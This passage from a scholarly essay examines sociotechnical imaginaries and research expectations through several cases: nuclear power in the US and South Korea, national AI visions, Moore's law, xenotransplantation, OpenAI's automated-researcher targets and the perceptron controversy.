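A vision can meet some of these conditions and not others. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 articles that use the concept, describes a Swedish case in which technical experts and some policymakers strongly backed a vision of technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air, but the vision found little resonance in wider society. In *The voyages of concepts* (2021), the sociologist Mark Carrigan argues more generally that if each condition can be met to a different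 degree, it is unclear whether two imaginaries that differ on all of them are the same kind of thing. Reporting how far a vision meets each condition would probably be more informative than stating whether it is an imaginary.

### Nuclear power in two countries

Jasanoff and Kim developed the concept by comparing nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Both countries had adopted the technology, and the same American campaign had promoted it in each. In December 1953, eight years after the bombing of Hiroshima, President Eisenhower set out a vision of peaceful nuclear power in his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations.

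In the United States, the government presented itself as the responsible regulator of nuclear power, a technology that might get out of control. Jasanoff and Kim call this imaginary "containment". Engineers contained radiation inside a thick building around the reactor, and lawmakers contained the financial risk by capping the industry's liability for an accident. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978.

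South Korea's dominant imaginary was "atoms for development". The state wanted reactors to help a poor, divided country industrialize, and it aimed to absorb the technology as well as import it. The wish to rebuild through science predated the reactors. In 1947 the newspaper *Donga-ilbo* ran a series of columns titled "Scientific Design for Reconstructing the Fatherland". South Korea also capped liability for accidents, but at a far lower level than the United States. *Containing the Atom* gives the 1975 limit as 3 billion won, or $6.2 million. The government later raised it to 50 billion won, still far below an American total of $10 billion. The low limits are consistent with a state more concerned with growth than with disaster, though a poorer country would probably have set a lower limit anyway.

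In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident made Americans doubt that nuclear power could be contained. Regulators tightened their rules, and people living nearby went to court to stop the restart of the site's undamaged reactor, arguing that the fear it caused would harm their mental health. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the regulator did not have to consider such harm. Regulators approved no new reactors until February 2012.

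South Korean newspapers also ran articles on nuclear safety in early April 1979, when a fault at the country's own Kori-1 reactor was in the news. But the fault was seen as a minor mechanical and electrical malfunction. The country kept building reactors, and eight more started up during the 1980s.

The United States and South Korea differed in a similar way after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. American officials stressed that the Soviet reactor had lacked a containment building like those in the United States. South Korea ordered two more reactors the following year. The new reactors' safety became a political issue in 1988, when the country was becoming a democracy, and the science ministry responded by inviting international experts to check the plans.

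An anti-nuclear movement did grow in South Korea. But when the country was to supply reactors of its own standard design to the North, many activists who opposed nuclear power, or sympathised with those who did, welcomed the plan as a way to ease tension and hardship. This is perhaps the best evidence in the comparison that the government's vision was collectively held, because these activists had good reason to reject it.

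The two governments also approached burying nuclear waste differently. The American Department of Energy planned permanent markers for a site in New Mexico to stop people in the distant future from digging there. The South Korean government offered local people development, promising $300 million, a yearly fee and the headquarters of the nuclear power company to the region that accepted a waste site.

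Much of this has other explanations. South Korea had no oil and was under military rule for most of the period. American utilities had begun cancelling reactor orders before Three Mile Island, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. Jasanoff and Kim write that the two imaginaries have "underwritten" the different responses, which is a weaker claim than saying the imaginaries caused them.

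### Why compare

People rarely notice an assumption that everyone around them shares. Someone who read only American hearings might conclude that nuclear policy is naturally about controlling a dangerous technology. The Korean case shows that people in another country could worry mainly about falling behind in the same technology. In its *Methodological Pointers*, the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society says that only comparison can fully reveal such taken-for-granted elements. It adds that such comparison doesn't necessarily aim to establish causes that hold across cases.

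The method is most convincing when the countries start from nearly the same thing. Hendriks and colleagues describe a study by Sebastian Pfotenhauer and Jasanoff of three governments that each imported the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's model of innovation. Britain confined it to Cambridge University, hoping to restore national leadership. Portugal spread it across a nationwide network to make up for what it saw as delayed development. Singapore used it to build global alliances that would compensate for its small size. Since the model came from one university, the differences must have come from the importers, but the three countries differed in size and wealth as well as in their visions.

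### Imaginaries and their neighbours

Several older terms cover some of the same ground. The table gives an AI example on each side of the line.

| Notion | AI example of the notion alone | AI example closer to an imaginary |
|---|---|---|
| Narrative: a story, which need not commit anyone to anything | AI is coming whatever we do and will change everything | Germany as the home of trusted, well-regulated AI, with laws to match |
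| Ideology: general beliefs about how to run a society | Markets choose better than regulators | America leads the world because it leaves its AI companies free to build |
| Plan: stated goals, dates and sums | UKRI's £1.6 billion for 2026 to 2030 | Britain as an "AI maker rather than AI taker" |
| Scientific paradigm: the methods and model solutions of a research community | Train a network on data instead of writing rules | A society in which trained networks widen access to loans and reduce crime |
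| Hype: inflated claims that fade when attention moves on | Chinese firms chasing the metaverse one year and language models the next | A state that funds AI through several such fashions as its route to national strength |

Richter's doctoral thesis, *Negotiating the future of AI* (2026), cites research by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach, who found that narratives about AI were very similar in the United States, China, France and Germany, while the imaginaries differed greatly. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project*, from the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, describes imaginaries as less explicit, less goal-directed and less politically accountable than policy agendas. Voters can ask whether UKRI has spent the £1.6 billion, but they would find it much harder to hold anyone to account for whether Britain has become a maker of AI.

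Imaginaries are harder to distinguish from paradigms, because scientists also have shared ideas about why their work matters, which STS scholars call "technoscientific" imaginaries. A preference for neural networks over rules is not one of these, but a belief that building intelligent machines is the noblest thing a scientist can do might be. Hype differs from an imaginary in that it doesn't last, so nobody can be sure which of the two a two-year-old vision is.

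### Forty interviews about AI

Vanessa Richter, Christian Katzenbach and Jing Zeng (2025) applied the concept to AI by interviewing 40 people from industry, government, universities, the media and civil society in the United States, China and Germany. They recorded who was promoting each vision, what kind of AI it involved, how desirable it was and for whom, where and when it was set, and what it might lead to. They identified three dominant imaginaries in each country.

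In Germany, officials, industry associations and NGOs imagined a race in which the country keeps its economic position through careful regulation. Academics, with growing support from NGOs and industry, saw AI as a tool under human control. Companies and unions put their hopes in cooperation across sectors and borders, and thought European rules were too general.

American government and industry also imagined AI as a race, but one for global dominance. Companies promoted AI as the key technology of the future and themselves as central to regulating it. Academics, NGOs, journalists and some industry researchers replied that AI is only a tool.

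Chinese interviewees described AI as a trustworthy solution to problems from inequality to crime. They also described China as a stumbling superpower that depends on foreign chips and on state support that favours giant companies over small, inventive teams. Finally, they described a restless technology industry that wants quick returns.

Some answers directly concern which research people pursue. One Chinese interviewee heard, when he finished his studies in Britain, that he might as well stay abroad unless his business was about AI, because national policy focused only on AI and semiconductors. Another complained that few people would do foundational research that brought no short-term profit. Several Americans treated the label "AI" as a way to get funding. In these cases people adjust their work to a vision whether or not they believe in it, much as the computer scientist with the triage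 program added a paragraph about hospital productivity.

The study's forty interviewees are too few to represent three countries, and the researchers found many of them through personal networks. The Chinese sample includes nobody from an NGO and no journalists, who declined to take part. Confidential interviews are also a poor way to study visions that are performed in public. The researchers defined imaginaries more broadly than Jasanoff does, to include undesirable futures. Under her definition, the Chinese complaint about quick returns would not count, since nobody interviewed seems to have wanted that future.

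Although the interviewees disagreed about much, the vision of AI as a race comes closest to being collectively held. It appeared in all three countries, and people who argued over regulation mostly agreed that AI decides a nation's standing and that falling behind would be a disaster. The "tool" vision belongs to a camp that defines itself against the others, and there is little sign of institutions built around it. The concept of a sociotechnical imaginary therefore still applies, but the vision people share is short on detail. "We must not be left behind" could justify spending on almost any kind of AI research. It gives a funder no reason to prefer neural networks to rules, or either of them to a year on a hospital ward, so national AI strategies have to supply the specifics.

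### From states to companies

Under the 2015 definition, companies can have imaginaries, and the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society names IBM and Apple as examples. Hendriks and colleagues cite work by Jathan Sadowski and Roy Bendor on how IBM and Cisco promoted the "smart city" with a story in which technology would rescue cities from crisis.

Extending the concept to companies makes sense for AI, where they pay for most of the work. But companies pass no laws and hold few public hearings, so researchers rely more on their advertisements, websites and product launches, all of which exist to sell something. It is also harder to say who collectively holds a company's vision, because employees join for a salary, can leave, and may not believe what the company says. American interviewees told Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng that firms talked about "AI" in public while staff talked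 about specific types of model, and that employees described the technology in more modest terms than the marketing material.

A vision that executives promote in public but engineers privately doubt looks more like hype than a sociotechnical imaginary. The case for calling it an imaginary would be stronger if the company kept spending on it through bad years, or if outsiders such as customers, universities and regulators began to plan around it. This distinction matters for company visions of AGI, because the spending is enormous and people disagree about whether the visions are sincere.

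### Objections to the concept

Scholars have applied the concept widely. Hendriks and colleagues found 1,823 publications that had cited its founding works by December 2021. The 306 articles they reviewed came from 150 journals and covered topics from egg donation to border control. A concept used this broadly may explain little about any particular case. *Unboxing the imaginary*, an article about how people in high-tech development imagine the future, argues that the concept is often so broad that it hinders the study of actual acts of imagining.

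Jasanoff saw the danger and tried to limit the term to visions that a community has adopted. Carrigan doubts that this helps. If scholars call a vision "communal" because it has spread, they can't explain its spread by saying it is communal. Scholars can avoid this circularity by looking for evidence of adoption other than popularity, such as opponents who argue from the same premise. The Korean activists provide such evidence, but scholars have yet to check most AI visions this way.

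Another complaint is that researchers infer imaginaries from official documents, which tend to record what elites imagine. Matthew Paskins of Aberystwyth University, reviewing *Dreamscapes of Modernity* for the British Society for Literature and Science, noted that one chapter mentions a skit that Rwandan schoolchildren wrote and performed about how computers would transform their lives, but does not discuss its content. Documents can mislead about elites too. DARPA staff wrote paragraphs on military value on researchers' behalf, and a historian who had only those paragraphs might wrongly attribute a vision of computerised warfare to the researchers.

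The standard reply is to combine documents with interviews, observation, images and studies of public controversies, in which less powerful people are more likely to speak up. This is good advice, but researchers have no agreed procedure for following it. Richter concedes in the thesis that how researchers apply the concept "remains vague" and varies considerably from study to study.

The emphasis on desirable futures is also odd, given that fear drives a good deal of science policy. The founding American case is about a technology that might run out of control. According to Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff*, Jasanoff accepts that such visions carry anxieties, but thinks that efforts to develop new technology start from a hope for something better. Her answer works for nuclear containment, where the desirable future is one in which the disaster doesn't happen. It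 works less well for people who would prefer that nobody built the technology. Some later work therefore widens the definition, such as a STEPS Centre abstract (2021) that refers to "desirable (or resisted)" futures. This helps with research on the dangers of AI, but it makes the first objection worse, because even fewer visions fall outside the definition.

The last objection is that researchers who study imaginaries seldom say what evidence would prove their claims wrong. S4D4C, a European project on science diplomacy, calls it "analytically redundant" to check whether visions of the future came true, because they shape policy from the moment people create them. A vision can indeed affect policy without coming true. In 2000 the European Union set out to become the world's most competitive knowledge economy by 2010, and that target could have redirected research budgets even if the EU missed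 it. But the claim that a vision shaped policy is a claim about the past that could be false.

Researchers applying the concept can conclude that no imaginary exists, as they did for carbon removal in Sweden. Showing that an imaginary exists but made no difference takes more evidence. That evidence might be private papers showing that officials chose on cost and added the vision afterwards for the press release, or two countries with similar economies and quite different visions that funded the same research.

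## Expectations: how a promise about the future becomes required research

A minister who believes that the country must not fall behind in AI still has to decide which AI work to fund. More specific claims about the future help with funding decisions like this, such as that surgeons will soon transplant organs from pigs, or that a program will be doing a junior researcher's work by a given month. STS scholars call such a claim an expectation if other people take it into account when they act. An expectation is narrower than an imaginary because people can believe it without sharing a picture of a good society.

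Sociologists of expectations study who makes a promise about the future, who believes it and what people do as a result, rather than trying to make better forecasts. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this approach as a shift from "looking into the future to looking at the future". Their main claim is that expectations are often performative, meaning that a statement about the future helps to bring that future about.

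### From an option to an obligation

Van Lente (1993) argued in *Promising technology* that people convert promises about a technology into requirements at several connected levels. He and Arie Rip, another Dutch scholar of technology, developed the idea in *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998). A membrane is a thin sheet that lets some substances through and holds others back. Desalination plants use membranes to remove salt from seawater, dairies to concentrate whey, and hospitals to clean the blood of patients with kidney failure. Van Lente and Rip argue that people spoke of "membrane technology" as a single promising field before much of a field existed.

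With membranes as the illustration, the mechanism works like this:

1. Somebody voices a promise, for instance that factories will be able to separate liquids without boiling them and so save energy.
2. Funders who find the promise credible give researchers protected room, which means money and time during which nobody expects a profit. The Dutch government set up a research programme on membranes in the 1980s.
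3. Other people have to take a position. A chemical company can join the programme, start its own or wait, but it now needs a reason for ignoring membranes.
4. The participants turn the promise into an agenda of problems to solve, such as how to stop membranes clogging.
5. The agenda becomes an obligation. Researchers who took the money owe results, and anyone who fails to deliver is at fault, although at the start nobody had to work on membranes at all.

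Partial results then give people grounds for new promises, and the process starts again.

People who make a promise often escape blame for breaking it. Pesch (2019) observes in *Democracy versus innovation* that when a technology fails, its promoters say that they had too little money, that there were too many laws or that society wasn't ready. The first two excuses are also requests for a larger budget or looser rules, so a failure can lead to more funding for the same technology.

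The membrane case is good evidence that a label and a programme can help to form a field. It's weaker evidence that the promises made the technology succeed, because membranes also turned out to be useful. Technologies with real potential attract promises, so it's hard to tell from a successful case alone how much the promises contributed.

### Moore's law

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, published a forecast of how many components manufacturers would fit on a chip over the next ten years. According to the Computer History Museum, he first wrote it as an internal document to encourage Fairchild's customers to use the most advanced chips in their new computers.

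Lecture notes from the University of Southampton give two versions of Moore's forecast. In 1965 he expected the number of components to keep doubling every year until 1975. In 1975 he expected it to double every two years. Over a decade, doubling every year multiplies the number by 1,024 (2¹⁰), while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32 (2⁵).

Intel, which Moore co-founded in 1968, could not keep to his forecast alone. Smaller components required new materials and manufacturing equipment, which other companies had to develop in advance. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, describes how Moore and his closest associates promoted the law throughout the industry for this reason. They also set up national and international technology roadmaps, which set out roughly what chipmakers would need from suppliers and when. By then the forecast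 had become a timetable, and a supplier that missed a date could delay everyone else.

Disco and van der Meulen (2009) go further and argue that the law held so well because people in industry, science and government judged their own and each other's work by it and directed their efforts towards the predicted values. They argue that the technical procedures for making chips can't explain its success. To behave this way, a company only has to think that its competitors are planning for the next doubling, not that Moore had discovered a law of nature. Moore himself came to a similar view, saying that the law had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress" (quoted in van Gerven, *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*).

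There are two reasons for caution. First, Mollick (2006) traces how the wording of Moore's law changed as it became a self-fulfilling prophecy, and a forecast that people keep rewording will look more accurate than it was. Second, the progress also depended on physics. IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* denies that the law was inevitable and credits engineers and market incentives, but it also says silicon's special properties may have allowed a few decades of such progress. No roadmap could have doubled the speed of airliners every two years. The roadmaps probably had more effect on how steadily the industry advanced than on whether it could advance at all.

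### Who believes the promise

Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissues in human patients, which fell badly short of its promise. In the early 1990s, new techniques for altering pigs' genes seemed to offer a way around the immune system's rejection of foreign tissue. One British company expected to be running clinical trials in 1996. Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons and policy staff about what had happened since, held focus groups with members of the public, and read documents going back two decades or more.

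Almost everyone quoted remembered the early optimism as naive. A government regulator said that whole-organ transplants had seemed "just round the corner", so the regulator's committee had a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, although some researchers hoped to use animal cells to treat the brain. The committee's membership still reflected what people had believed when they set it up, which shows that the expectation had lasted longer than the evidence for it.

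Brown and Michael use the "certainty trough", a model from the sociologist Donald MacKenzie, to describe how confidence in research varies with people's distance from it. Researchers doing the work are uncertain because they see what goes wrong. People who use the research without doing it, such as investors and officials, are the most confident. Outsiders and competitors are doubtful, often on moral or economic grounds. A graph of uncertainty against distance from the laboratory therefore starts high, dips and rises again.

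The interviews partly fit the model. A researcher at the Roslin Institute, a centre of cloning research, predicted that stem cells would run into the "same brick walls as xenotransplantation". The chair of a kidney patients' organisation said patients thought stem cells had overtaken animal organs. But a kidney surgeon with experience of xenotransplantation research also expected fewer obstacles with stem cells, because the surgeon considered it unnatural to put a pig's kidney into a person. Scientists seeking investors complicate the model further, because they make confident claims about their own uncertain results. Brown and Michael answer that such scientists have two roles, and that as entrepreneurs they are users of the knowledge they produce as researchers.

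Brown and Michael call their material a "small fieldwork snapshot", and a handful of interviews can illustrate the certainty trough but not confirm it. If the pattern holds generally, the people who approve research budgets, who are mostly users of research, would tend to be surer of a technology than the people they pay to develop it. Their confidence sometimes proves right eventually. Surgeons began transplanting gene-edited pig kidneys into living patients in 2024, 28 years after the date the British company had in mind.

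### Promises as a way of governing

Joly's *On the economics of techno-scientific promises* examines what happens when governments and industries run whole areas of research on inflated promises. He calls the result a regime, meaning a stable set of rules and routines, and his main examples are biotechnology and nanotechnology.

A promise in such a regime needs an urgent problem to solve. In 2004, an American official listed pollution, hunger, blindness and disease among the problems nanotechnology might remedy, and concluded that it would be unethical to halt progress. European policymakers more often appeal to competition, arguing that if Europe arrives late, it won't be able to afford its welfare states. The urgency makes it harder to ask whether something else would solve the problem better. Joly writes that in the 1980s, molecular biologists who promoted genetically modified crops were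 eager to present ordinary plant breeding as an old technology with no potential left.

Promoters also make the technology seem inevitable. Moore's law is a useful model for them because there is no point in debating whether to have progress that follows a "law". Joly thinks the consultancy Gartner does something similar with its "hype cycle", a curve on which every technology goes through inflated hopes and disappointment before it matures. Nobody has to answer for the promises that led to the disappointment if it is only a natural phase.

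Promoters treat the public as an obstacle. They expect citizens to let them work undisturbed and then to be happy customers, and they call people who object irrational. A 2006 report to the European Commission asked for "a culture which celebrates innovation". During the French debate on genetically modified crops, promoters accused activists of denying treatment to children with cystic fibrosis by opposing a maize plant that was supposed to produce a medicine. It later emerged that the medicine could be made in other ways. Promoters can also damage their own case by telling investors that a technology is revolutionary and telling worried citizens that it is nothing new, because each audience sometimes hears what the other was told.

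For research funding, the most important part of Joly's argument is how alternatives disappear. People begin with several possible technologies, promise one, and then come to regard it as a necessity. The chosen technology improves with use, and the neglected ones fall behind, partly because nobody uses them. Joly cites Vanloqueren and Baret, who found that investment in genetically modified crops had locked out farming methods based on ecology.

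Joly offers no ready-made rule for when to choose a technology. An early choice can lock in the wrong one, but a technology that nobody backs may never develop. Even afterwards, people can't rule out that a neglected path would have been better. He also admits that he risks treating some technologies as promise-driven by nature, when the same technology might develop differently in another country. Urgency is also sometimes real, as when a government funds a vaccine during an epidemic. The government is then right to hurry, and the people urging it to do so aren't manipulating anybody.

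His alternative is "collective experimentation", in which a group starts from a concern of its own and tries things out. His examples include open-source software and plant-breeding projects that involve farmers. He expects this to be slow and worries that many people will wait for others to do the work. The computer scientist who wanted to spend a year on hospital wards was proposing something close to it, because she would have started from what nurses need rather than from what AI might do for the economy, as the funding call did.

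### OpenAI's automated researcher

OpenAI has set two target dates for its promise to automate research. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reports that by September 2026 the company planned to have a system with the abilities of a "research intern", which would speed up the work of human scientists. By March 2028 it wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher that could run projects independently. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, appear to have first announced these dates publicly in a livestream on 28 October 2025. The ambition predates these targets, as The Information described automated AI research as "the holy grail for companies like OpenAI for quite a while".

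In this case, the protected room is computing power. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* reported the research goal together with a $1.4 trillion plan for computing. Shah (2025), in *OpenAI will have 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028, Sam Altman*, noted that OpenAI had also just finished converting itself into a public benefit corporation, which gave it new ways to raise capital. The goal of an automated researcher does not explain all of this. Altman described the company's work as resting on research, products and infrastructure, and OpenAI would have needed many chips just to run ChatGPT for its customers.

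OpenAI also had to turn the promise into a list of tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman as saying that the company would rather build an automated researcher and define what that means than "satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, but people have argued about the details for years. A researcher's job is easier to divide into tasks that a company can work on and test.

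The two goals require different work. The intern due in September 2026 was meant to speed up research that people direct, so OpenAI could build it by improving its systems at separate parts of a project. The researcher due in March 2028 has to run whole projects, which includes deciding what to try next and noticing when an approach has failed.

OpenAI announced in September 2026, its target month, that it had met the intern goal. It had set and defined the goal and judged the result itself, whereas the teams in DARPA's speech-recognition contests did not judge their own results.

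There is the least public evidence on whether outsiders had to take a position. Journalists repeated the dates, but they could do that without committing to anything. Better evidence would be a rival laboratory that moved its own deadline, or a university that dropped a research project because it expected a machine to be doing that work by 2028.

### What researchers say about promising

For the doctoral thesis *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, Galanos (2023) interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, mostly between 2017 and 2019. Many complained that hype made people expect or fear too much, but many also admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to win funding. One said that there were no honest salesmen around, only very good ones. Another, given the pseudonym Otto Sensious, said that in a research proposal he had to be "kind of bullish" about what the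 work might achieve.

A researcher Galanos calls Lloyd Fluidic explained how a researcher's promise can become a funding call that the same researcher then answers. In his example, he advises a research council that Britain should work on soft robotics (robots made of flexible materials), the council publishes a call that uses his wording, and he applies and gets the money. To outsiders, he appears to be responding to a requirement. Fluidic gave this as an illustration and didn't document an actual case, so it shows what an insider thinks is possible but not how often it happens.

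Other interviewees disagreed. Connie Converse, a professor who works on conversational AI, said that reviewers at the EPSRC, Britain's main public funder of AI research, notice when applicants oversell and want to see a concrete problem and a plausible method. She found the European Research Council more interested in visionary proposals, and had never won one of its grants. A marine robotics researcher saw a benefit in hype. Enthusiasm for machine learning let him do careful basic research that he thought no company would fund, because nobody yet knew whether it would work.

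Galanos concludes that promises in the British grant system seem to lead to more promises rather than requirements, because funders reward a good proposal more than a good outcome. This complicates van Lente and Rip's account. Fluidic, too, said there were few checks after a grant was awarded. If this is right, the obligation falls mostly on the next applicant, who has to promise at least as much. That still affects which problems researchers choose, but it gives them less reason to solve those problems.

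Nearly all the interviewees worked at or near one robotics centre that two universities share. Few were women, and most were academics, although companies make most of the loudest promises about AI. The interviews took place before ChatGPT was released. They are good evidence that respected researchers exaggerate and will say so in confidence, but they can't show how common such exaggeration is.

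*Taking a Pulse on How Generative AI is Reshaping the Software Engineering Research Landscape* (Trinkenreich, Calefato and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent survey of people who had published in six leading software engineering conferences and journals. It received 457 responses between June and September 2025. Of the researchers who answered, 58% felt pressure to link their work to generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) or to collaborate with AI researchers. One wrote that in a project proposal "you MUST mention something about GenAI; otherwise, you're irrelevant". Another felt that the field had become "a second-class AI community".

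The 58% doesn't show how many people felt pressure from funders in particular, because the question combined two behaviours, linking and collaborating, with three possible reasons: staying relevant, making progress in the field and securing funding. The percentage may also describe only the 339 respondents who used generative AI in their research, since most of the survey's main charts cover that group. Researchers who care about AI, for or against, were probably more likely to reply, and Trinkenreich and colleagues first handed out the survey at a workshop on AI and software engineering.

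Researchers may also feel pressure to study generative AI because it matters to their field. It has changed how people write software, so a software researcher who ignored it would miss much of what is happening. One respondent said that generative AI reminded him of blockchain, but most of those who use it in their research expected it to have a large impact within a year. To distinguish pressure to study something important from pressure to pretend that it is important, the survey would have needed to include questions about what people gave up to work on AI and whether they thought it was worth it.

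### Did the forecast make a difference?

Robert Merton, the American sociologist who described the self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948, used the example of a bank. If enough customers believe a rumour that a sound bank will fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

A forecast is self-fulfilling if acting on it makes the predicted event more likely, and self-defeating if acting on it makes the event less likely. It is merely accurate if the event happens and was equally likely whether or not people acted on the forecast. We can't observe what would have happened if people had responded differently, so classifying a forecast has to rely on indirect evidence.

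| Kind of forecast | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|
| Self-fulfilling | Plans and budgets cite the forecast, people work harder when they fall behind it, and progress is slower where nobody used it |
| Self-defeating | People take precautions because of the forecast, or postpone work that they would otherwise have done |
| Merely accurate | The same thing happens among people who hadn't heard the forecast or didn't believe it |

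Moore's law meets the documentary requirement for a self-fulfilling forecast, because there were roadmaps and companies planned by them. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* compares it to the laws of economics, which depend partly on material scarcity and partly on what powerful people announce. But every major chipmaker knew about the forecast, so there is no chip industry that worked without it to use as a comparison.

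The Technium, a blog by the technology writer Kevin Kelly, describes a forecast that may have been accurate without being self-fulfilling. A trend curve implied that people would reach space and the Moon far sooner than even optimistic enthusiasts believed. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on schedule in 1957, and American astronauts landed on the Moon twelve years later. If the experts didn't believe the curve, they are unlikely to have been working to keep up with it, though Kelly leaves open whether it was self-fulfilling. Sputnik is a better example of a merely accurate forecast than the Moon landing, because in 1961 President Kennedy publicly promised a landing by the end of the decade, and NASA organised its work around that promise.

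Warnings are the most familiar self-defeating forecasts. If climate forecasts frighten governments into cutting emissions, the worst of those forecasts won't come true. Hopeful promises can also defeat themselves. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* examines two areas of nanotechnology, flexible electronics and drug delivery, in which promises were broad and open-ended. Policymakers liked these promises, but companies were reluctant to invest in any particular product because nobody had said what customers would want. Each company waited for another to move first. Vague promises about AI "transforming healthcare" could make a hospital supplier hold back in the same way.

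Many failed forecasts are simply wrong rather than self-defeating. Xenotransplantation had money, committed companies and a regulator ready for whole organs, but the trials expected for 1996 still didn't happen on time because the immune system had further ways of rejecting a pig's organ. Belief in a forecast gets people to try, which often matters a great deal, but it can't guarantee that they will succeed.

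OpenAI's intern is harder to classify. The company wanted automated research before it named a date, and it had strong commercial reasons to build better agents, so it might well have reached the same point by late 2026 without promising anything. If laboratories that had set no such date built equally capable systems at about the same time, the forecast would seem to have predicted the result without causing it. Internal records could be evidence that the date did matter, for example if managers moved staff or chips from other projects in the summer of 2026 to meet the deadline. Until such records are public, it's safest to conclude only that the date shaped what OpenAI announced. It may or may not have made the system arrive sooner.

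## Three funding turns in AI history: perceptrons, Lighthill and the Fifth Generation

The records that could settle OpenAI's case are still private. Older cases are easier to examine because historians have read the letters and interviewed many of the people involved. American neural-network research lost its support during the 1960s, and British AI lost much of its support after 1973. In the early 1980s, a Japanese plan prompted large programmes in Britain and the United States. If shared visions of the future influence funding, at least one of these cases should show it.

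### The perceptron's promises

In July 1958 the US Office of Naval Research (ONR) presented Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron to the press in Washington and announced that it was paying for the work. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected a machine that could "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". According to *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), the audience watched a $2 million IBM computer simulate a perceptron, which correctly identified whether a square was on the left or the right in 97 of 100 trials. The perceptron grouped pictures by how much they overlapped on its "retina", so it hadn't learned what a square was and would have treated a triangle in the same place as the same thing.

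The publicity helped the funder as well as the inventor. Marshall Yovits, who handled the grant at ONR, told Olazaran that a government organisation needs press releases to keep its public support. Rosenblatt later complained that the newspapers had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", though he had helped attract some of the coverage himself.

Rosenblatt's group built a machine, the Mark 1, with 400 light sensors. Fixed and mostly random wiring joined the sensors to 512 "association units", and adjustable connections joined those to eight output units. An output unit multiplied each incoming signal by the strength, or weight, of its connection, added up the results and fired if the total reached a threshold. The training rule slightly raised the weights on the active connections when the unit should have fired but didn't, and lowered them when it fired wrongly. Rosenblatt proved that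 this procedure always reaches the right answers in a finite number of steps if some setting of the weights produces them, and much of the later dispute was about that condition.

### What Minsky and Papert proved

Marvin Minsky went to school with Rosenblatt in the Bronx and worked on neural networks before becoming a leader of symbolic AI at MIT. He and Seymour Papert began a systematic study of the perceptron's limits around 1963 and published it as *Perceptrons* in 1969.

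The smallest example of such a limit is "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Take an output unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights w₁ and w₂ and a threshold θ. To compute XOR it has to meet four conditions:

| First input | Second input | Right output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 < θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ ≥ θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ ≥ θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ < θ |

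Adding the two middle rows gives w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2θ. The first row makes θ positive, so 2θ is greater than θ and the last row can't hold. No weights satisfy all four rows, however long the training lasts.

One extra unit between the inputs and the output solves XOR. It fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. With w₁ = w₂ = 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the output unit receives 1 when one input is on and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 when both are. Rosenblatt's association units could do this job, so his machine could in principle compute XOR on two points. The important theorems in *Perceptrons* are about larger pictures.

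XOR is the two-point case of parity, which is whether the number of lit points is odd or even. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron can compute parity only if at least one association unit receives a signal from every point on the retina. In the Mark 1, a unit could receive signals from at most 40 of the retina's 400 points. Connecting a unit to every point would also defeat the purpose of the perceptron, which was attractive because it combined many small, local observations.

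Their other main example was connectedness, or whether the lit points form a single figure. Suppose each association unit sees only a small patch, and a long figure is in two pieces. A change at either end joins the pieces, but changes at both ends leave two pieces again. For the perceptron to answer correctly, its total must start below the threshold, and either change alone must push it above. No unit sees both ends, so making both changes adds the two increases and pushes the total even higher. The perceptron therefore reports one piece when there are two. This is the XOR problem again, with the ends of the figure as the inputs.

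These mathematical results still hold, but they apply only to networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert expected extensions to several adjustable layers to be "sterile", but they did not prove this. Early researchers already knew that intermediate units would overcome some of the limits, but they had no reliable way to train those units.

Rosenblatt had said much of this himself. In a 1962 book he listed fifteen open problems, including how to train the earlier layers of a network. The two he called the "most baffling impediments" to progress were separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations. His colleague David Block, reviewing *Perceptrons* in 1970, added that people can't see at a glance whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots either. Block saw the simple perceptron as a first step towards more complicated networks,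 and thought Minsky and Papert had mistaken it for the final design.

### Did the book cut off the money?

Olazaran found that two other leading neural-network projects were already in trouble by the mid-1960s, before the publication of *Perceptrons*, the book usually said to have killed the research. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford University moved into adaptive filters and antennas, and the group at the Stanford Research Institute gave up neural networks for a robot built on symbolic methods. Minsky's objections had circulated since the late 1950s, however, and the researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that these objections had done damage well before the book appeared.

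Minsky and Papert spoke openly about money as a motive for opposing neural-network research. Minsky told Olazaran that neural-network researchers "were trying to get money to build bigger machines" that seemed to be going nowhere. In *One AI or Many* (1988), Papert admitted to "some hostility" behind the research and said that he and Minsky had thought funding was being wasted on misleading applications. He also complained in the essay that the standard history had cast him in a fairy tale.

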